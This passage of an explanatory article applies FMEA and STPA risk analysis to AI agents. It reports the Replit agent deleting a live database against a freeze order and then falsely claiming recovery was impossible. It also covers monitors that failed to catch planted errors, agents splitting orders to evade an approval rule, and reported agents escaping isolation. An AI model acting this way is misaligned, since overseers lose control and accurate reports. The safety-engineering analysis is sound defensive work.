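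| Factor | Needs more monitoring | Needs less monitoring | FMEA rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handling financial data, health tasks, changing critical systems | Scheduling, summarizing, writing a biography | S |
| Reversibility | Payments, deletions, sent messages | Work in a test environment | S |
| Affordances | Free choice of tools, memory that lasts across sessions | Predefined tools and workflows | O and D, and S through permissions |

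Affordances are the hardest to place. Letting an agent choose its tools freely and keep a long memory makes failures more likely and harder to notice, which affects the occurrence (O) and detection (D) ratings. Severity rises with the reach of the agent's permissions, even if the model makes the same mistake, such as a single wrong argument. If the refund tool accepts one order at a time, a wrong call costs the retailer $120, which rates a 4 on the invented severity scale. If it accepts a list of orders, one wrong call could refund 500 of them and cost $60,000, which rates an 8.

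Reversibility also depends on timing. If the payment system held every refund for an hour, a check could cancel a wrong one before the money left. That delay would improve the detection (D) rating but not the severity rating, because a wrong refund that nobody cancelled would do just as much damage.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a platform that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr's account, the agent still deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

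The agent then said that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

The stakes were high because these were live business records. The agent could reach them because the application used a single database for both development and live data, which SaaStr didn't know. Partnership on AI lists deletion as an irreversible action, but this deletion could be reversed because a recoverable copy existed. To rate reversibility, a team therefore needs to know whether there is a backup and whether someone has tested it, as well as the type of action.

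An FMEA worksheet would need two rows for this incident: "deletes live records, when the user has ordered a freeze" and "states that recovery is impossible, when a backup exists". With a working backup, the first failure alone wastes some hours of work. The second does harm only if data are missing. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the two failures together could have caused SaaStr to lose its records permanently. An analyst who strictly followed the 1980 military standard would not have examined this pair, because the first failure was easy to detect.

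The cause column also needs care. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked at empty query results, and several news reports repeated this. In a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its actions. The logged commands are better evidence of what happened.

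Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduces, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database. The radiotherapy task group ranks forcing functions as the strongest measures and training as the weakest. Separating the databases is close to a forcing function, while an instruction in capital letters is more like training. The separation prevents the failure only as long as nobody gives the agent access to the live database. Recovery still requires a person who knows the procedure, because Replit's rollback leaves databases unchanged by default and the live database must be restored separately.

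### Sorting an audit agent's warnings by severity

Monitoring software can raise far more warnings about an agent than staff can read. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, 2026) used severity levels adapted from FMEA and a military safety standard to decide which warnings a person should see. The levels are catastrophic (1), critical (2), marginal (3) and negligible (4), and warnings at levels 1 and 2 go to people.

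They tested this on an agent that examines a company's documents for liabilities missing from its accounts. The agent was an early version with two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the step meant to compare documents received none. It therefore reported no problems in any document, whether or not the document had any.

The researchers generated 120 sets of ten documents for fictional manufacturers. They planted one error in each of 100 sets, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates, and ran the agent on these sets both with and without the error. With the 20 sets that had no planted error, this made 220 runs. Rule-based and statistical monitors produced 10,453 findings:

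| What the monitor flagged | Findings | Level | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted fields that the document doesn't support | 10,057 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Other anomalies within one run | 79 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Unusual concentration of time in one stage | 74 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Less complete extraction than in other runs | 23 | 2 | People |
| Fewer documents processed than declared | 220 | 2 | People |

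People would have had to read only 243 findings, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of them came from a fault in the test setup. The simulator counted hidden macOS files as documents, so it declared 20 documents per run instead of ten. The agent had processed all ten real ones. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and point out that the reduction is even larger without those findings.

The other 23 findings concerned the agent itself, but some may not be real faults. The monitor flagged runs that scored more than two standard deviations below the others. If the scores followed a normal distribution, it would flag about five of 220 runs by chance.

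None of this helped to find the planted errors. The researchers had expected the monitors to behave differently in runs with an error, but runs with and without one were indistinguishable. The agent misread documents in the same way whatever they contained, and the resulting warnings hid any sign of an accounting mistake. These monitors would have a detection rating (D) of 10 for the five types of planted error.

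The most important defect also got the wrong severity level, so no person would have reviewed it. The agent read every document as an invoice, which produced most of the 10,057 findings in the first row and, according to the researchers, left it unable to notice subtle accounting errors. Their definition of level 2 includes missing significant findings, but this monitor's findings were all level 3. The levels came from the monitors, each of which had a suggested severity before the test began, and nobody assessed the effect of each finding.

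The method also defines ratings for probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects), but the experiment used only severity. Boston and colleagues argue that estimating the other two requires a system in real use. But even a rough probability rating would have drawn attention to a defect that appeared in all 220 runs.

The study's more useful idea is to compare how many findings of each kind appear in each run. Every run produced about 46 warnings about unsupported fields and exactly one about missing documents. A warning whose count hardly varies probably has a single cause, so a person can investigate one example. Grouping the findings this way would have reduced 10,277 of them to two questions, one about the agent and one about the simulator.

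### Failures that arise between agents

The audit agent's steps formed a single pipeline. When several agents have their own roles and goals, some failures arise only from their interaction. Reid and colleagues describe six kinds for systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. The examples are hypothetical:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents accept an earlier agent's error and build on it | A forecasting agent reads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and others buy materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks |
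| Communication failure | Agents understand a message differently | "Stable" means "no longer failing" to an agent that manages a power grid, but "fixed" to one that writes public notices |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents that use the same model share a blind spot | Five fraud-checking agents all pass the same new scam |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | A panel adopts the first agent's one-sided marketing plan |
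| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what another knows or will do | One agent orders games consoles for a surge in demand while another raises their price by 250% |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue conflicting goals | One agent splits orders into $9,999 purchases to avoid another's $10,000 approval rule |

In the last two examples, every agent does its assigned job, so a worksheet that listed only individual agents' failures would have no row for the loss.

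Reid and colleagues deliberately leave out severity because it depends on the organisation and the use, but they suggest a way to measure it for a cascade. A tester inserts the single misread figure into a sandboxed copy of the supply chain and adds up the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport that follow. The retailer could do the same with one wrong order date and count the resulting refunds, emails and stock changes.

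#### Measured rates in simulated offices

Ma and colleagues built simulated workflows to measure how often such failures happen, and ran each with ten models from seven vendors:

| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Five service agents compensate one customer | The payments together exceed a shared cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| An agent asks a specialist agent for staff or other internal data | Restricted data reach someone not entitled to them | 70 of 90 (78%) |
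| Agents choose a reviewer for a contract | The contract bypasses the reviewer who has the relevant policy | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| Sales notes pass through several agents into an email | The email misstates whether a discount has been approved or submitted | 38 of 150 (25%) |
| An agent reviews a powerful manager's claim that a supplier caused an incident | The official report wrongly blames the supplier | 24 of 120 (20%) |

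The first workflow closely resembles the retailer's. Each agent kept its payments within its limit, and no single agent broke its own rule. Agents under stronger pressure to perform paid more and checked the customer's payment history less often.

These percentages are too high to use as occurrence ratings for a real office, because the researchers designed the workflows to expose particular failures, and the compensation test included a customer who was trying to take advantage. Still, four of the five failures occurred with all ten models, and no model was the safest on every workflow.

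A worksheet row is more accurate if it includes the conditions under which the failure occurred. The report wrongly blamed the supplier in 20% of runs when the manager made the false claim about the supplier, and in 1.7% when an intern made the same claim. In a smaller test of 48 runs, the manager's power over the reviewer appeared to matter more than the job title, though the difference could be due to chance.

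#### Where later steps caught the error

The discount workflow shows how a true statement can gradually become false. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they personally favoured an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out that qualification, the customer record listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved. Across the runs, the first summary misstated the decision in only 3 of 146 cases, but it misrepresented how tentative the information was in 137. The customer record misstated the decision in 43 of 150. Partnership on AI lists summarizing as a low-stakes task, which is accurate only if no later step depends on the summary.

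Later steps sometimes stopped an error. Of the 96 errors that appeared in handoffs in the discount workflow, 60 were caught before they reached the customer. The contract failure passed through every stage to approval in only 6 of 240 runs. But in the restricted-data workflow, the agent that relayed the specialist's answers passed on 70 of 73 disclosures. A team therefore can't assume that all its handoffs have the same catch rate, and should test each one by planting errors there.

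The restricted-data workflow also let the specialist agent check what the requester was allowed to see, but the agent didn't do so in any of the 90 runs. An optional control like this deserves no credit on the worksheet until tests show that the agent uses it.

When the researchers changed the workflow so that each request carried the requester's permissions, no restricted data reached the wrong person in 20 new runs, and the agents still answered the request every time. Similar repairs to the other four workflows left three failures in 80 runs, all in the discount emails. Each set had only 20 runs, all on one model, so even a set with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor before applying it to a real system. If the observed rate is zero, the result is also zero, so a team should start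 from the upper limit instead.

An automated auditor that reviewed the repaired workflows reported 30 other problems, about half of them ordinary operational failures. The results don't show whether the repairs caused any of these, but a team that re-rated only the repaired row would miss them.

The auditor also needs a detection rating. It read the agents' messages alongside the company's rules, whereas Boston and colleagues' monitors mostly measured how the documents were processed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found all 44 planted failures in 100 runs. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs, and some of those problems may have been real. With Grok 4.20 and the same instructions, it found only 18 of the 44 failures, which would raise D to 10.

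## Whether ratings part by part make sense for open-ended systems

In the simulated office where five service agents overpaid a customer, each agent stayed within its own limit. A team rating the agents one by one could have given all five low ratings, and the company would still have lost money. Because of cases like this, some safety engineers argue that FMEA is the wrong method for AI systems, however carefully a team chooses its ratings.

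Khlaaf argues that FMEA comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often, whereas software fails systematically. For example, if two processes can update the same record in the wrong order, the program will go wrong whenever they do, until somebody changes the design. A trained model is even harder to analyse, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf adds that a method aimed at component defects misses failures that emerge only in the whole system.

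A systematic failure still has a frequency, because customers ask different things, so the objection about randomness is weaker than it seems. If the assistant always gets the deadline for sale items wrong and 2% of customers ask about it, the assistant fails in 2% of conversations. That rate gives a usable occurrence rating (O) as long as the mix of questions stays the same.

The rest of the argument is harder to answer. Rating a system part by part assumes that:

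1. each part has its own function
2. the team can list the ways in which each function can fail
3. each failure mode has predictable effects
4. the team can study one failure at a time
5. harm begins with a failure.

A language model seems to break all five. In the retailer's assistant, the same model interprets the question, writes the answer, chooses the tool and fills in the order number. Whether it does each task correctly depends on the wording of the conversation, and the harm from a wrong answer depends on who reads it. The model is also what the Department of Defense called a single failure point, an item whose failure stops the system because nothing else can take over. Looking for smaller parts inside the model helps little, because Rismani and colleagues found that a generative model's architecture is difficult to divide into components.

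### A correct answer that harms someone

Suppose a couple share an account with the retailer. One of them moves out and orders boots to her new address. Her former partner, whom she is avoiding, logs in and asks where the latest order is, and the assistant gives him the address. The answer is true, the order record supports it, and the retailer's rules allow account holders to see delivery details.

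*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a calendar agent reschedules meetings that clash. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as the user wants, but its email to colleagues reveals the appointment. The tools that read the calendar, move the event and send the email all work properly.

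Both cases count as failures, as a defender of FMEA could argue, once the team has written a rule against disclosing private information. But the worksheet has no step for finding missing rules, so the assumption that harm begins with a failure is only as reliable as the team's list of requirements.

Such a list tends to omit safety requirements, as Khlaaf's example from self-driving cars shows. One requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake or swerve sharply. Without the safety requirement, a car could meet its specification and still cause a crash.

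### A retrieval fault behind a fluent answer

Suppose that retrieval returns no passages while staff rebuild the search index. An ordinary search page would show the customer an empty list, but the assistant's model answers from its training and sounds as confident as usual. This happens in 300 conversations a month, and in 240 of them the model still gives the right deadline (invented figures). The failure mode therefore has no effect on most of these customers but costs a few of them the price of their boots.

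The occurrence rating depends on which failure the team counts. Counting empty retrievals gives a rate of 0.6%, a 7 on the radiotherapy scale, while counting wrong deadlines gives 0.12%, a 5. A grounding check would probably flag most of the 300 answers, since no passage supports them. But the log would record them as hallucinations, and the team might rewrite the model's instructions when the index needed fixing. The audit agent's constant misreading hid the planted errors in much the same way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which proposes an "AI-FMEA" with a column for observable signals, warns that changes in the retrieved documents can pass straight through to the output.

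FMEA handles this case better than the disclosed address. Under the 1980 military standard, analysts already had to examine a second failure on top of one that nobody could detect, and the model's fluency makes the empty retrieval hard to detect. A short program could count the passages before the model receives them. If there were none, the assistant would tell the customer that a member of staff will reply. The retrieval failure would then have one predictable effect, and the team could study that failure on its own.

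### Agents acting together

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated during the July 2026 hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that together they reached results none could have reached alone.

An FMEA can have a row for the loss of isolation, with a reasonable estimate of what one agent would do next, but it is harder to estimate what hundreds would do together. Even a worksheet with only 30 rows has 435 possible pairs of failures and 4,060 groups of three. Engineers study failures one at a time partly to keep the work finite, which is reasonable when failures seldom interact. But agents that read one another's messages interact constantly. Reid and colleagues warn that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe, so low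 risk ratings for each agent are weak evidence that the group is safe.

### Rating functions and uses

One reply is to rate the system's functions instead of its parts. The retailer's assistant answers policy questions, tracks orders, issues refunds, advises on repairs and passes difficult cases to staff. Each function can have its own rows, although one model performs them all.

The worksheet lists the functions separately, but they aren't separate in the model. Suppose a developer rewrites the model's instructions to make it sound friendlier, and it also starts promising refunds more readily. That edit has raised O in the refund rows. After any change to the model or its instructions, the team therefore has to measure every function again, including those it didn't mean to change.

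Under Khlaaf's proposal for operational design domains, a team assesses risk separately for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and nobody certifies a generic vehicle. To describe a use, the team works through five headings:

- the application
- the people involved
- the routes by which harm can arise, such as data or interfaces
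- protected characteristics, such as age or disability
- the assets at stake.

The heading for people distinguishes the end user from the data subject, the person the data describes. In the shared-account case, this could prompt someone to ask whose address the assistant is giving out. That is an advantage over an ordinary worksheet, although someone still has to think of former partners.

The proposal still uses ratings, however. It ranks each hazard by severity multiplied by probability, and Khlaaf leaves estimating the probabilities to later research. In her example, a language model that produces biased text is an "occasional" hazard, with a probability between 0.1% and 10%. That range covers roughly 4 to 10 on the radiotherapy occurrence scale. A retailer that samples its own conversations can estimate the probability of failure in one function far more precisely than anyone can for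 a general model.

Narrow uses make failure modes easier to list and effects easier to predict. They do nothing for failures that interact.

### Rating what passes between parts

A team can also accept that the model is one indivisible part and rate what goes in and out of it. Rismani and colleagues treated their image generator this way, giving it the single function of producing 16 images per prompt. For the support assistant, the analysis might begin like this:

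| What passes | What can go wrong | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy passages to the model | None arrive, or they are out of date | Count them and compare their dates with the current policy |
| Order data to the model | They belong to another customer | Match the account number |
| Refund call from the model | Wrong order, amount or card | Compare each with the order record |
| Reply from the model | False, incomplete or harmful text | No complete check exists |

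The refund call fits FMEA's assumptions well. Each of its three fields can be missing, malformed or wrong, which gives nine failure modes, and the team can work out what the payment system would do in each case. They can do this even though the model might produce a wrong order number for many different reasons.

The reply doesn't fit this method, because its failure modes are as varied as the text. Rating each interface therefore confines the open-ended part of the problem to one row but doesn't solve it. This is still useful to the retailer, whose money can leave only through the refund call, but it would be much less useful to a company whose product is advice.

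The approach also misses the disclosed address. The order data belong to the right account and the reply is true, so a team that checked only for missing, malformed or wrong data would find nothing to report.

### Keeping FMEA for the parts that suit it

The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* describes the method as best suited to hardware and mainly used to verify that no single component failure can cause a catastrophic system failure. A retailer can do the same check on its assistant without rating the model. The team assumes that the model may call the refund tool with any arguments, then checks whether the other parts would prevent a large loss. For example, if refunds are capped at the price paid, one bad call can't cost more than one order.

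All of FMEA's assumptions except the last hold reasonably well for the payment system, the order database and the refund tool. Each has a clear function and a short list of failure modes, such as timeouts and changed data formats, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* includes among tool failures. Retrieval and filters are less clear-cut because many of them are also trained models. Retrieval may find or miss the store-credit rule depending on how the customer phrases the question. But it chooses from a fixed set of documents, so a tester can tell whether it chose the right one, which is often impossible with free text.

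Khlaaf would probably accept this limited role. She lists FMEA among the assessments of hardware components that belong in a broader system assessment, and she objects to teams using it as the whole assessment. Gutfraind and Bier include FMECA in their catalogue and point to the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson for interactions in complex software.

### How STPA works

Leveson, whose work is the basis of STPA, explains in the *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even if no component has failed. The analyst therefore looks at how the system controls what happens, and treats failed components as only one way control can break down.

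The basic unit of the analysis is a control loop. A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a process model, which represents the current state of the process, and a control algorithm, which contains the rules for choosing actions.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the loop with a spacecraft about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer's process model then wrongly shows that the craft has landed, so the computer disables the thrusters and the craft crashes. Thomas notes that the framework applies with or without component failures. The legs, the sensor and the program could all have behaved as their designers intended.

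STPA doesn't rely on most of the assumptions behind FMEA. The analyst starts from a loss and works back, which doesn't require a failed part or a complete list of failure modes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to people losing control of AI systems, points out that each AI could operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

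### One hazard analysed both ways

One hazard at the retailer is refunding more than it owes on an order. In an invented example, a customer returns a $120 pair of boots and emails to ask for a refund. She gets no reply, so she asks the assistant the next morning, and it correctly refunds her. That afternoon, a staff member reads her email, sees no refund on the order record because the record is designed to update overnight, and refunds her again.

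An STPA would go through four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is the retailer's money, and the hazard is a total refund larger than the amount owed.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws the assistant and the staff as two controllers of the same payments. Both rely on the order record for feedback.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers when "issue a refund" would be unsafe, using four types listed in Thomas (2013), *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*. The necessary action may be missing, as when nobody pays a customer who has returned her boots. An unsafe action may occur, as when somebody refunds an order that a colleague has already refunded. The action may come too early or too late, for example before the boots reach the warehouse. Or it may stop too soon or go on too long, as when the assistant continues past the returned items and refunds the whole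 order.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons why a controller would refund an order twice. Here the feedback is up to a day old, so the second controller's process model is wrong. The resulting requirement is that nobody can issue a refund until the payment system has checked the total already paid on that order.

An FMEA of the refund tool would probably also list double payment, with a lost confirmation as the cause. The reference number that blocks a repeated call wouldn't stop the second refund here, because the staff member's payment has a different number. The cap on each refund wouldn't stop it either, since both payments are for the correct amount.

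| | FMEA of the refund tool | STPA of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The tool can pay twice | The retailer can refund more than it owes |
| Cause found | A lost confirmation leads to a second call | Two controllers rely on an order record that is out of date |
| Control | A reference number for each refund | A running total for each order |
| Priority | From S, O and D | None |

A process FMEA that followed the customer's request through the staff's work might have found the second route. STPA makes that route harder to miss, because the analyst has to include everyone who can issue a refund in a diagram and ask what each one knows.

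STPA doesn't estimate how often this happens. If the accounts show 25 such refunds a month, O is 3, and the monthly loss is $3,000, more than the estimated $1,680 from unsupported policy answers. If they show one a year, the team has more urgent work. It makes sense to give the new scenario its own row in the FMEA and rate it like any other. Rismani and colleagues advise starting STPA earlier than FMEA, because the way a system's parts work together is often harder to change than the parts themselves.

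### Requirements that software can enforce

STPA can also handle the correct answer that discloses an address. In the version that Doshi and colleagues adapted for agents, the team lists everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, and what each person values. The opposite of each value is a potential loss. A calendar user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. From this loss, Doshi and colleagues derive the requirement that emails about rescheduled meetings contain only essential details.

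They then turn the requirement into a rule that a program can apply: no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and block it, allow it or ask the user. It could also require certain calls, such as an email to every attendee after a meeting is moved.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the calendar agent, using software that searches for sequences of steps that violate a requirement. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The search covered only sequences up to a set length and didn't involve a working agent. The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. If nobody marks the appointment's title as private, the program will let the email through.

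For the retailer, the equivalent rule would be to show a delivery address only to the person who placed the order. The assistant can't apply this rule because the former partners use the same login. But the retailer could have the assistant show the delivery date and never the address. This would prevent the harm without anyone having to estimate how many customers share an account with someone they fear.

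### What STPA leaves unsolved

*STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds every cause that other techniques find, and more. The text-to-image study can't confirm this for generative systems, because the same person carried out both analyses.

STPA doesn't show what happens inside the model either. Rismani and colleagues found it difficult to divide a generative model's architecture into components, and equally difficult to draw it as a control structure. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool built around a language model. The tool's controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. Both concern the system around the model, and an FMEA of the tool's functions could have included them too.

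Both methods also depend on the analyst's diagram. If it shows two agents as isolated, the analyst has no interface to rate and no feedback between them to examine. The retailer can reduce the risk of missing a connection by drawing every place where one agent can write and another can read, whatever its purpose, such as the notes field on an order. The assumption that a team can list what might go wrong then holds only for the connections it has drawn, not for any the agents find themselves. To look for those, the team has to run the agents together. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this in stages, starting with simulations and increasing the possible damage only gradually.
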